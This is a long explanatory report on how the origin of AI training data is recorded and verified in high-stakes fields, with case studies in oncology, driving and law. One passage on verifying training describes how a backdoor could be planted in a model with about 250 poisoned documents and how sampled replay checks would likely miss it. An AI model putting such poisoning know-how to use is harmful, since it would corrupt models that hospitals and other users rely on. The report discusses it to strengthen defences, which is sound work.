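AI-text detectors make too many mistakes to settle individual cases. The builders could instead include some charts that popular models misread in a recognisable way. A doctor who repeatedly gives the same wrong answer as one of those models warrants closer review. The builders could also ask the supplier to record how each assessment was written, for example with screenshots, but these records create their own risk.

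### The breach at Mercor

In spring 2026 hackers broke into the systems of Mercor, a company that had been valued at $10 billion and supplied OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) says that Mercor confirmed the attack had come through LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects software to different AI models. Someone had planted malicious code in a LiteLLM update.

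The stolen material included personal information about contractors. The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), an AI-written entry in its register of incidents, lists biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Social Media Today, citing TechCrunch, reports that the hackers published internal messages and videos that allegedly showed contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the attack may also have exposed AI developers' training methods, though this is less certain than the loss of personal data.

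Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. By 23 April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions, one of which covered more than 40,000 people.

The reports describe theft, but an intruder who can copy a supplier's files may also be able to alter them, so a customer would want to compare its copy with a record made before the break-in. The customer would also need to know that it was using that supplier's data. A hospital that builds on a general model usually can't find out which companies supplied the expert data, so it can't tell whether a breach like this one affects its own system.

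Shared suppliers also weaken the common safeguard of using one company's model to check another's. A hospital might rely on the two models making different mistakes, but if the same contractors wrote data for both, following the same instructions, the models may have learned some of the same errors.

Some of the lawsuits concern the origin of the data. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, plaintiffs in one suit accuse Mercor of monitoring contractors' computers, giving clients what it recorded, and training clients' models on material that other companies may own. Mercor strongly disputes these claims, which remain allegations. Checking contractors' qualifications can't remove the risk that they submit material someone else owns. A doctor might answer a task by pasting in a private protocol from a hospital where they used to work. The record would name a real expert and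 the medicine would be correct, but neither the doctor nor the supplier would have had the right to sell the protocol.

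## Recording and proving where training data came from

An inspector might ask where an item of training data came from, whether anyone has changed it, whether the builders trained the model on it, and whether it affected the model. Answering each question requires a different technique.

| Question | Technique | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Where did it come from? | Documentation | Whether the document is true |
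| Has anyone changed it? | Hashes, signatures and append-only logs | Whether it was right to begin with |
| Did the builders train on it? | Proofs of training | Whether training on it was a good idea |
| Did it affect the model? | Data attribution | How far to trust the estimate |

### Writing the history down

A datasheet is a document that explains why someone made a dataset, how they collected it and what its limits are. Kalokyri, Kalantzopoulos and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Model Passport* that developers usually fill in such forms by hand after finishing the work. Their "passport" for health AI collects much of this history automatically and gives each dataset and model an identity that others can verify. They demonstrated it on a model that outlines prostate lesions, using data from more than 14,300 patients.

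They also want records of the radiologists' expertise and years of experience, because these can affect the outlines a model learns from. To limit storage, however, the passport covers only the model developers finally select. Trying 50 other models on the same test set would make the selected one look better than it is, and an inspector might never learn that the developers had done so.

The World Wide Web Consortium's PROV standard gives such records a common structure. Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, describe its three basic classes. An entity is a thing, such as a chart or a label. An activity is something that happens to it, such as labelling, and an agent is the person or program responsible. A record for one invented sepsis case might look like this:

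| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Chart 04417, version 3: adult intensive care, first 48 hours |
| Source | Hospital B's records, extracted on 3 March 2026 by script 2.1 |
| Question | Did the patient have sepsis and, if so, from which hour? (SOFA-2 criteria) |
| First label | Sepsis from hour 31. Doctor 12, intensivist, 14 years in practice, 10 March, 14.05–14.19 |
| Second label | No sepsis. Doctor 27, infectious-disease specialist, 6 years in practice, 11 March, 9.40–9.52 |
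| Evidence seen | Chart only; neither doctor treated the patient or saw the other's label |
| Tool | Labelling program 5.2, AI suggestions switched off |
| Adjudication | Sepsis from hour 33. Doctor 3, intensivist, 21 years in practice, 16 March |
| Reason | Doctor 27 had not opened the blood-culture result |
| Permission | Hospital B allows commercial training; identifiers removed |

In PROV's terms, the adjudication is an activity that "used" the chart and the first two labels, and the final label "wasGeneratedBy" that activity. If Doctor 27 often missed culture results, the builders could follow these links to find every final label that depended on that doctor's work.

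Vonderhaar and colleagues checked one of their records by using it to rebuild a simple linear model in a spreadsheet. This is a good test of whether a record is complete, but nobody could rebuild a large language model that way. Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025) say in *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* that developers still make little use of such records. Keeping them takes extra work and produces a lot of data, and the benefits often come much later.

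### Showing that nobody has changed it

A supplier can protect the sepsis record against later changes in four steps:

1. **Hash the record.** A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing even one character gives a different one. With a secure function, nobody has a practical way to find two files that share a fingerprint.
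2. **Sign the fingerprint.** The supplier uses a secret key to produce a signature, which anyone can check with a matching public key.
3. **Add it to an append-only log.** Each new entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 50, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 51.
4. **Give the latest fingerprint to an outsider.** Otherwise, the supplier could secretly rebuild and re-sign the whole log.

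For a large dataset, the supplier can build a Merkle tree by combining the fingerprints in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one is left. To prove that a chart belongs to a set of 10,000, the supplier then needs to show only about 14 other fingerprints. The supplier should add random text to each chart before hashing it, because otherwise an outsider could guess the contents of a short record and check the guess against its fingerprint.

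After a break-in like the one at Mercor, customers could use such a log to check whether their data had changed. But if a contractor had pasted in a chatbot's answer under a doctor's name, every fingerprint and signature would still be valid. A signature proves only that someone used a particular key, and that person could be a colleague of the key's owner or someone who stole it.

### Proving what the builders trained on

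Builders could log 10,000 excellent charts and then train on something else. A trainer can rule this out with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the private data.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain the method in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The trainer first publishes fingerprints that commit them to specific data and model weights, then writes the calculation as a large set of equations. The checker sends random challenges, and a trainer who has cheated will almost certainly give an inconsistent answer. Each round of challenges halves the problem, so checking a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds.

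*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, October 2025) applied the method to LoRA fine-tuning. Before training, the trainer publishes fingerprints of the dataset, the starting model and the training plan. For each step, the trainer proves that the examples came from that dataset and that the update followed the plan. Software combines these proofs into one, which a laptop can check in under a fifth of a second. The plan can include limits, such as a cap on medical examples, and the trainer can prove that it respected them without revealing any example. When the researchers deliberately changed the learning rate, the proof failed.

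Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) also proved LoRA fine-tuning in *zkLoRA*, on models with up to 13 billion parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves only the score that a finished model achieves on chosen text, rather than each training step. This can confirm a test result for a secret model but doesn't reveal what data the model was trained on.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) describes software that checks only a random sample of training steps. For every step, the software logs fingerprints of the data and of the model before and after the update. The model's starting fingerprint must match its final fingerprint from the previous step, so the trainer can't slip in an extra update between steps. A random number computed from the completed record then determines whether the software replays the step, so the trainer has to commit to the record before finding out whether the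 step will be checked.

The table compares the four systems. The costs for zkLoRA and *zkLLMPoT* come from Xia and colleagues' review.

| System | Models tested | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akgül and colleagues | Size not given | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step | Every LoRA update |
| Liao and colleagues | 3–13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds per step, about 1,000 times the step itself | Every LoRA update |
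| *zkLLMPoT* | 1.1–13 billion | 41–131 seconds for most of the calculation on 512 tokens | A finished model's score |
| Liu and Sharma | 0.1–2 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory at 2 billion parameters | Every update logged, 1% replayed |

Akgül and colleagues' timings are hard to judge without the model's size. Their reported 10,000 steps per pass is also inconsistent with 200,000 examples in batches of 64, which would take only about 3,100 steps.

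Even at the slower rate of 249 seconds per step, a hospital could prove a 500-step fine-tuning run in about 35 hours, which would be practical for a small set of expert examples. But neither LoRA system proves how the starting model was trained, so the inspector's proof about the doctors' charts would not cover the web text.

### Catching a false step

The 3/*n* rule for testing applies here too. If 1 per cent of the steps in a training run are false, 300 independent random checks will catch at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), however long the run is.

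Replaying a sample of training steps is much less likely to catch cheating concentrated in a few of them. Liu and Sharma tested attacks spread evenly through training, and detected them about as often as their theory predicted. But in the experiment on poisoned pretraining, 250 documents planted a backdoor, and an attacker could fit that many undeclared documents into four batches of 64. Replaying 1 per cent of steps would have only about a 4 per cent chance of catching this. A 95 per cent chance would require replaying more than half of all steps. Concentrating the documents might make the attack less effective, but a hospital shouldn't rely on that.

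*Training Witnesses* also depends on several assumptions. The hashes and signatures must be secure. Trainers must register each run in advance and count an abandoned run as a failure, or they could keep restarting until no check caught them. They must also be unable to tamper with the recording program, even though it runs on their own computers. In the fast version, the only protection against tampering is that the program's code is scrambled. Relying on scrambling is probably the weakest assumption, since cryptographers soon broke a well-known early scheme of this type. Liu and Sharma also describe a slower version that proves the recording program ran correctly.

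Specialised hardware can also run training in a sealed environment and sign a statement of what it ran. Xia and colleagues note that this is fast but requires trust in the chip's manufacturer.

Liu and Sharma's log can also show whether a particular passage was in the training data. It matches exact sequences of tokens, so it could miss a paraphrase. It also wouldn't flag poisoned data that the trainer declares, because it doesn't measure data quality.

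### Estimating which examples mattered

A model can train on a chart and learn almost nothing from it. Data attribution estimates how much each example affected a particular output. The direct method is to retrain the model without the example and compare the results, but doing this for each of 10,000 charts would take 10,000 more training runs.

Influence methods use gradients to estimate how much a training example affected the model's result on a test example. An example's gradient is a list of numbers that shows how quickly the model's loss on that example rises as each parameter increases. TracIn's score for a training example and a test example is Σ *η* (*g*₁ · *g*₂), summed over saved versions of the model, where *η* is the size of the training step and *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the two examples' gradients.

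Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the loss gradients are *g*₁ = (3, 1) for a training example and *g*₂ = (2, −1) for a test example. Their dot product is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5, so with a step size of 0.01, training once on the first example lowers the loss on the second by about 0.05. A positive score means that the training example helped reduce the test loss. Classical influence functions also account for the curvature of the loss, which is described by a matrix *H*. They estimate that removing one of *n* training examples raises the test loss by *g*₂ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*₁/*n*. For a large model, *H* is far too big to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it.

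*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes a common accuracy test, the linear datamodeling score. Researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the data. They predict each retrained model's output by adding up the influence scores of the examples in its subset, then measure how well the predictions rank the actual outputs. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no better than chance. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses a more direct check, retraining without the top-ranked examples to see whether the output becomes less likely.

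The results of such tests have been mixed. In 2022 Juhan Bae and colleagues found that influence functions often poorly predict the effect of retraining a neural network. Tyler Chang and colleagues later searched more than 160 billion tokens of training text for the sources of an 8-billion-parameter model's factual answers. Their influence method was best at finding text that changed the model's predictions, but keyword search was better at finding text that stated the fact. An inspector looking for the source of a dose the alarm learned might therefore do better with keyword search.

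A high score can also be misleading. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that an example may score highly because of a feature that only accompanies the relevant one. Charts that seem to have taught the alarm about lactate might instead have taught it about one hospital's template. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that redundant examples make attribution less accurate. If 50 charts are nearly identical, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, even if the alarm depends on the group. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) notes that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report the one that supports their claim. Builders who use attribution in an assurance case should therefore choose the method before seeing the results.

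### Choosing data for a robot's safety filter

In *Data-Attributed Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, Li, Li and Chen (2026) used influence scores to select training data for a safety filter. The filter adjusts a simulated robot's commands to keep it away from obstacles, and a neural network predicts how risky each possible setting of the filter would be. The researchers scored the training samples mainly by their influence on predictions for the riskiest cases, then removed the 10 per cent they considered most harmful and retrained the network.

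The network's prediction error fell by 35.5 per cent. In a layout with 16 obstacles, the robot's collisions fell from three to none. With a single obstacle, the two versions behaved identically.

It is doubtful that the influence scores caused this improvement. The original network had 1,050 training samples, but the one trained after the 10 per cent cut had 661, which is 90 per cent of about 735, so the two networks may have started with different data. Removing only 5 per cent produced almost the whole gain, which fits that explanation. The researchers also chose which samples to remove by their effect on test cases, and they don't mention a separate set for measuring the final error.

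Another problem is that the paper uses the TracIn formula, in which a positive score marks a helpful sample, but treats positive scores as harmful. It counts 80.8 per cent of the samples as harmful, which would be a strange result for data that had trained a working network. The code may use the opposite sign, but if it doesn't, the researchers removed many of their most useful samples.

### Known origin and usefulness

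In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) at the software company Red Hat say that provenance helps users assess whether data are fit for purpose. A provenance record can supply facts for that assessment, such as a patient's age or the definition of sepsis. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (Armstrong, 2026) examines a different question, whether the origin of data can predict how useful they will be.

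Armstrong tested whether software could work out a text's origin when no record existed. A classifier was 98.7 per cent accurate at identifying which of seven language models had written a passage about financial risk. Accuracy fell to 53.1 per cent after another model paraphrased the passages, and to 29.0 per cent after it rewrote them in the style of company filings. Builders who lose a provenance record therefore can't count on working out the origin from the text.

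In a second experiment, a model wrote 160 passages, trained on half of them and repeated the process for three rounds. Armstrong compared several ways of choosing which half to keep. The table shows how quickly the model got worse at predicting human-written text.

| Passages kept | Runs | Average rise in perplexity per round |
|---|---|---|
| Those hardest to match to a known source | 5 | 7.37 |
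| Those a separate model found most predictable | 5 | 7.54 |
| A random half | 3 | 7.39 |

Choosing by source had no clear advantage, but the experiment could easily have missed a small one. With five runs per rule, the difference between the first two rules had to be about 1.5 points for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. All the passages came from the same model, so the experiment compared how recognisable they were rather than documented histories.

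The competition mathematicians' solutions show more clearly that a known origin doesn't make data good for training. Du and colleagues knew who had written the solutions and what their qualifications were, but the solutions were much worse training data than another model's traces. A known origin doesn't make data safe either, since a trusted contributor can poison a dataset.

The alarm's builders could test whether a set of charts is useful by training one copy of the model with the charts and one without, then comparing the copies on recent patients whose labels came from other doctors. They can use the provenance record to help choose those patients. If every chart came from one surgical ward before 2020, the test should include medical patients, other hospitals and current practice.

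## Expert-trained systems in medicine, driving and law

Companies rarely publish controlled comparisons of training data for the systems they sell, so outsiders have to learn from individual cases. A case can show that a kind of failure is possible or that a design is workable, but not that the training data caused the outcome, because products differ in many other ways.

### Watson for Oncology

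Watson for Oncology was an IBM product that ranked treatments for cancer patients. In 2012 IBM arranged for specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York, to train it. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) gives the most detailed account of the training, based on parts of two internal IBM presentations from mid-2017. For each type of cancer, one or two doctors trained the system on patient cases that they and IBM's engineers had invented. Lung cancer had 635 of these cases and ovarian cancer had 106, and IBM chose the numbers without statistical advice.

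Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, gave the presentations. He reported that customers and IBM's own medical specialists had found several unsafe recommendations. In one, the system advised chemotherapy plus bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carries a warning that it can cause fatal haemorrhage. Customers also complained that the advice departed from national guidelines, and doctors abroad found it often didn't suit their patients. A Florida doctor told IBM that his hospital couldn't use the product for most cases.

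IBM told STAT that it had released 11 updates in the past year, some of which added national guidelines. Fortune (2018) quotes IBM's objection that the report was not "an accurate or timely representation". Memorial Sloan Kettering believed that the bleeding patient was part of a system test, and the documents don't mention harm to any real patient. The hospital also defended the hypothetical cases, arguing that old records reflect outdated treatment and that invented patients can cover a wider range of options. IBM had started with historical cases and then decided that hypothetical ones worked better, but STAT doesn't report results from that comparison.

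Norden largely blamed the training cases. That is plausible, but a system trained on thousands of real New York patients might also have recommended drugs that hospitals elsewhere couldn't obtain. The case is stronger evidence that provenance matters. An IBM senior vice president said publicly that Watson had taken in all of the hospital's data, including its historic patients. A buyer who believed this would have thought the advice reflected a whole hospital's experience, when it reflected the preferences of one or two doctors for each type of cancer.

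IBM's main evidence for the product was concordance, the share of cases in which Watson's advice matched that of a hospital's own doctors. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review, found 26 studies with concordance ranging from 23.2 to 95.83 per cent. Three examples show that the averages could hide weak areas. *Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine, current applications and future role* describes an Indian study of 638 breast cancer patients, *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* cites a Thai study of several cancers, and *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* covers 250 patients in Shanghai.

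| Study | Overall concordance | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|
| India, breast cancer | 90% | 35% (HER2-negative tumours) |
| Thailand, several cancers, past cases | 81% | 56% (cervical cancer) |
| Shanghai, bowel cancer | 91% | 72% (stage II rectal cancer) |

The Indian study also reported agreement of about 80 per cent for patients whose cancer had not spread and 45 per cent for those whose cancer had. An overall figure of 90 per cent can't be the average of those two, so the study must have counted agreement in more than one way. Studies often defined agreement generously. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) counted a match if the doctors' choice was among the treatments that Watson marked "recommended" or "for consideration".

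Concordance is hard to interpret even with a strict definition. Low agreement may reflect local prices, which were the main reason for disagreement in one Chinese study. High agreement may mean only that Watson recommended what the doctors already planned. Norden himself wrote that the studies had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". Some were also not independent of IBM. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system’s recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021), a Thai study, had IBM employees as co-authors. Concordance also doesn't measure whether patients did better with Watson. IBM sold much of its Watson Health business in 2022.

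### Newer medical systems

Google's AMIE, a research system that interviews patients by text and suggests diagnoses, was trained on a much broader mix of data. Tao Tu and colleagues, who described it in *Nature* in 2025, fine-tuned a general language model on medical exam questions, about 99,000 transcripts of real consultations, and small sets of answers and summaries written by clinicians. The transcripts were noisy and covered too few conditions, so the team also had the model play both doctor and patient in simulated consultations about more than 5,000 conditions.

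In a blinded trial, actors played patients in 159 scenarios. The AI system AMIE made more accurate diagnoses than 20 primary-care doctors, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 qualities. But the doctors had to use text chat, which few of them normally do, and because the patients were actors, the trial couldn't measure how the advice affected patients' health.

In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reported a prospective study of AI Consult, a tool that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. The study compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits in ordinary care. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. There was no significant difference in how many patients said they felt better.

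AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, a general model, with instructions adapted to local guidelines. Clinicians mainly constrained and tested the system, so the study provides little evidence about clinician-written training data. It does show that a web-trained model can reduce errors in real clinics if experts build the right checks around it.

### Learning from good drivers

Driving is a useful comparison because companies can record expert behaviour cheaply and simulate mistakes without hurting anyone. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) of the self-driving company Waymo tested how far imitation could go by training a neural network on about 30 million examples of expert driving. The network received a simplified overhead view of the road, traffic lights and other vehicles, and predicted the car's path for the next two seconds.

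Their more detailed count is 26 million examples from about 60 days of driving, or about five examples a second. Consecutive examples were therefore nearly identical, and the data covered far fewer situations than the total suggests.

The network could also learn the wrong rule from correct examples. Its inputs included the car's recent path, and expert drivers always slow down before a stop sign, so it could learn to stop only when the car was already slowing. In use, it would then never begin to slow. Bansal and colleagues removed the past path from half of the examples so that the network had to rely on the sign.

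Good drivers' records also contain few recoveries from bad positions, which is how small errors come to compound. The researchers created the missing examples:

1. They took a recorded path and, at its midpoint, moved the car by up to half a metre and turned it by up to 60 degrees.
2. They calculated a smooth path back to the original route and trained the network to follow it.
3. Some of the altered paths hit other vehicles or left the road, so they added penalties for both.
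4. For a random half of the examples, they switched off imitation and trained the network only on the penalties and other information about its surroundings.

They then simulated several situations, with 20 variations of each. The network trained by imitation alone never recovered after starting out of position on a bend, while the final version always did. The final version hit a parked car in 10 per cent of tests, compared with about half for the others. It did less well behind a slow car, where it sometimes tried to overtake and grazed the edge of the road. It also drove a real car, but the researchers did not yet consider it fully competitive with conventional planning software.

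On 10,000 recorded examples, the network trained by imitation alone predicted the expert's path more accurately than the final version did, but drove far worse. Watson's concordance studies had the same weakness, since they also scored a system by how closely it matched an expert.

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) combined imitation with reinforcement learning at Waymo, using data from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. In simulation, they penalised the network for coming within a metre of another object or the edge of the road, and left it to learn everything else about good driving from the human examples.

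The researchers ranked ten-second stretches of driving by how likely each was to lead to a collision or near miss. The table shows how often the simulated car hit something or left the road after training on the hardest tenth of the data.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all stretches | Distance covered, compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
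| Imitation with practice in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest stretches, the combination had 38 per cent fewer failures than the best form of imitation. Over all stretches it did slightly worse, though that difference could be due to chance. It also covered less distance, so some of the safety gain may have come from hesitant driving. The simulation was also flawed because the other vehicles followed their recorded paths and couldn't react. The researchers classified 40 failures of the combined method, and in 15 of them another vehicle hit the car after it had departed from the recording.

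The choice of training data mattered about as much as the reinforcement learning. A car trained by imitation alone failed on 9.74 per cent of the hardest stretches when it learned from all the data, but on only 5.79 per cent when it learned from the hardest tenth. Training on only the hardest hundredth raised the failure rate to 7.66 per cent and made the car worse on ordinary roads. For a sepsis alarm, this suggests that intensivists should spend extra time on difficult charts but still include ordinary ones.

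Both Waymo papers are now out of date. Current systems still learn from recorded driving, but many also use large-scale simulation and models pretrained on web data. Waymo said in December 2025 that its cars combine a fast system for processing sensor data with a vision-language model, based on Google's Gemini, that helps in rare situations. In February 2026 it announced a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates virtual worlds, to create scenes its cars have seldom or never recorded. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 starts from a pretrained vision-language model and learns from driving records that include a written reason for each manoeuvre.

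Waymo also has extensive feedback from real use. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving and found 85 per cent fewer crashes involving suspected serious injury or death. That result reflects the whole vehicle, including its sensors and rules, so it can't be credited to expert demonstrations. Despite this lower crash rate, Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

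### A legal model built on a general one

A mistake in legal research can lose a case or a lot of money, but it seldom costs a life. In 2026 Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw and the Reuters news agency, released the Thomson-1.0 models for legal, tax and news work. Chen, Parker and colleagues, in *Thomson*, describe how they made the large version from Qwen3.5-397B, a general model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained and released. They acknowledge that they had no control over the data behind it. They added their own material in four stages:

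1. **Values.** They changed how the model handled politically contested topics, partly with answers that experts had edited.
2. **Further pretraining.** They trained it on 200 billion tokens chosen from more than 19 trillion. About a third were the company's documents, a third were model-written versions of those documents, and a third were general text meant to preserve existing skills.
3. **Merging.** The further pretraining damaged general skills, so they averaged the new model's weights with those of the earlier one.
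4. **Post-training.** They trained it to prefer better answers, then used reinforcement learning with questions and rubrics from experts.

The 200 billion tokens are few by current pretraining standards. Thomson Reuters says it has used less than 10 per cent of its own content so far.

Experts wrote questions only in their own specialties and were told not to use language models. They also refined the rubrics, which score an answer from 1 to 7 on four to six criteria. The scores are combined using a geometric mean, so a very low score counts more than it would in an ordinary average. Five 7s and a 1, for example, give 5.1 instead of 6. Chen and colleagues also use a veto for some basic failures, such as not producing the type of document requested.

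They also found a way to use expert text without training the model to copy its style. A program generates a question from a legal document, and the model works on it without seeing the document. A second model, which can read the document, gives one hint at a time. The finished trace is in the first model's own words but is guided by an expert source. No lawyer takes part, so mistakes by the second model could go unnoticed.

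The project cost an estimated $40 million, including staff, computing, experts and outside partners. The final training run for the large model cost less than $450,000, or about 1 per cent of the total. Neither figure includes what Alibaba spent on Qwen or the decades of editorial work behind the company's databases, so another organisation might not be able to repeat the project for the same amount.

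The table compares the large model with the Qwen model it started from. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson-1.0-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Seven public legal tests, average | 63.2 | 69.6 |
| Long legal tasks (one of the seven) | 70.6 | 85.7 |
| Legal research with the same tools | 87.3 | 88.9 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 73.7 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 60.3 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 |

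The training clearly made the model more competent at several kinds of legal work. Chen and colleagues say that only coding showed mild forgetting, but the factuality and robustness scores also fell, and both matter more than coding in a high-assurance setting. The robustness score comes from only two tests, but its drop still suggests that gains in competence can come with losses elsewhere.

Thomson Reuters claims that its training and human expertise produce gains that access to the right content alone does not. The legal research test with the same tools checks this claim fairly directly, and it showed a gain of only 1.6 points. Tax and news research each gained 3.7 points. None of these results separates the effect of the experts' questions and rubrics from that of the rest of the training.

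In a blind comparison, 35 attorney editors wrote 3,035 tasks, about two-thirds of them legal, and chose between Thomson's answers and those of leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. On legal tasks, they preferred Thomson's answers 54 to 64 per cent of the time and the rival model's 26 to 33 per cent. They mostly found Thomson's answers more complete and useful, while ratings for legal soundness were close. Thomson had access to the company's legal databases and the other models had web search, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

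The databases don't obviously explain the preference either. The editors preferred the full system on 41 per cent of legal tasks and the same model without its tools on 40 per cent. A version with only news search did much worse against the full system than the model with no tools, which suggests that giving a model an unsuitable tool may be worse than giving it none.

Independent evidence is still limited. SiliconANGLE noted at the launch that the results had not yet received extensive outside validation. Thomson Reuters has given academics access and has released the smaller model, *Thomson-1.0-Small*, for anyone to test. The testing company Vals AI ran several tests on the large model, which scored 44 per cent on one about tax, compared with 88 per cent on Thomson Reuters' own tax questions. A customer who saw only the internal result would get a very different impression of the model,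 although the outside test may be harder.

### Problems that begin with the data

For a 2021 paper on data problems in high-stakes AI, Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 AI practitioners working in fields such as health, farming and credit in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. They used the term "data cascade" for an early data problem that causes further trouble later, often after the system is in use. Of the practitioners, 92 per cent had experienced at least one cascade, and 43 per cent had experienced one because the people handling the data knew too little about the field.

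The interviewees were not a random sample, and the study predates the widespread use of large language models. In 2024 Dora Zhao and colleagues interviewed 30 dataset curators and also found difficulties at every stage from planning to maintenance, although they were studying fairness. Watson fits the pattern, since customers complained years after IBM had decided how to train it.

The Thomson project involved its experts earlier. Chen and colleagues recommend that experts test and revise the labelling instructions on five to ten deliberately difficult examples before the main work begins. After that, only disputed labels go to adjudication. Thomson's experts also pointed out faults in data collection plans and proposed new training tasks. Experts rarely had that much influence in the papers that Díaz and Smith reviewed.

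### How the cases compare

| System | Coverage | Feedback from real use | Independent testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson for Oncology | Hypothetical patients from one hospital's doctors | Complaints from hospitals | Many hospitals measured agreement, some with IBM's involvement |
| AI Consult | General model with local guidelines | Nearly 40,000 clinic visits | Physicians reviewed records, but OpenAI helped run the study |
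| Waymo's 2018 and 2022 research | Real driving, plus synthetic mistakes or simulated practice | Some road driving in 2018, simulation only in 2022 | Company tests only |
| Thomson-1.0 | General model plus legal, tax and news material | Tasks written by attorney editors | A few outside tests, and a small model that anyone can examine |

Driving has the clearest feedback, because a collision is easy to recognise and a simulator can repeat the situation thousands of times. Cancer doctors may wait months for an outcome and never learn what another treatment would have done.

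A sepsis alarm is closer to the cancer system. When doctors give antibiotics after an alarm and the patient stays well, nobody can be sure whether the treatment prevented sepsis or the alarm was false. Builders can reduce this problem by first running the alarm with its scores hidden from staff and comparing those scores with what happens to the patients. Doctors will still treat many of these patients on their own judgement, but the alarm won't have influenced the outcomes used to test it.

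## What safety standards and regulators ask of training data

A trial with hidden scores would give the sepsis alarm's builders good evidence, but an inspector also needs to know how that evidence supports the decision to use the alarm. Making that connection is the job of an assurance case. The University of York developed a method for writing one for machine learning, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, explain its six stages with the example of a car that has to recognise stop signs:

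1. **Scope.** Engineers work out what the model must do for the whole car to be safe. Here, it must detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of video frames once the car is within 80 metres.
2. **Requirements.** They turn this into something they can measure, such as a minimum accuracy score that must also hold in rain, fog and glare.
3. **Data.** They specify what the data must contain, collect the data and check them.
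4. **Learning.** They train several models, record their design decisions and choose one using internal test data.
5. **Verification.** They test the chosen model on data collected independently of its development.
6. **Deployment.** They check that the model still meets its requirements inside the real system.

Each stage has a template for part of the argument that covers the claim, the context in which it holds, any assumptions and the evidence. In the data stage, builders have to show that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The stop-sign images came from Germany, so the engineers had to remove signs that British roads don't have. They also added synthetic images of heavy rain because there were too few real ones.

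*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a simulated emergency-braking system and counts 34 pieces of evidence that the full process produces. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* gives the English health service's own advice on using the method. AMLAS is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before use, and Paterson and colleagues say that language models are not their main concern. It therefore suits the alarm's risk score better than a language model that explains the score.

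### A short argument for the sepsis alarm

Suppose the builders claim that, in the adult intensive care units of three named hospitals, the alarm catches at least 80 per cent of sepsis cases two hours or more before onset. They would need a similar claim about false alarms. The argument assumes that nurses continue their usual checks. The figures are invented.

| Property | Requirement | Evidence |
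|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Every chart comes from adult intensive care, with labels based on current criteria | Provenance records give each chart's unit, date and sepsis definition |
| Complete | At least 200 sepsis cases from each listed group, including transplant recipients | A count for each group |
| Accurate | Fewer than 5 per cent of labels are wrong | Auditors reject 12 of 400 random labels, so the rate is probably between 1.3 and 4.7 per cent |
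| Balanced | At least one training chart in five shows sepsis | A count, and a correction to the finished scores |

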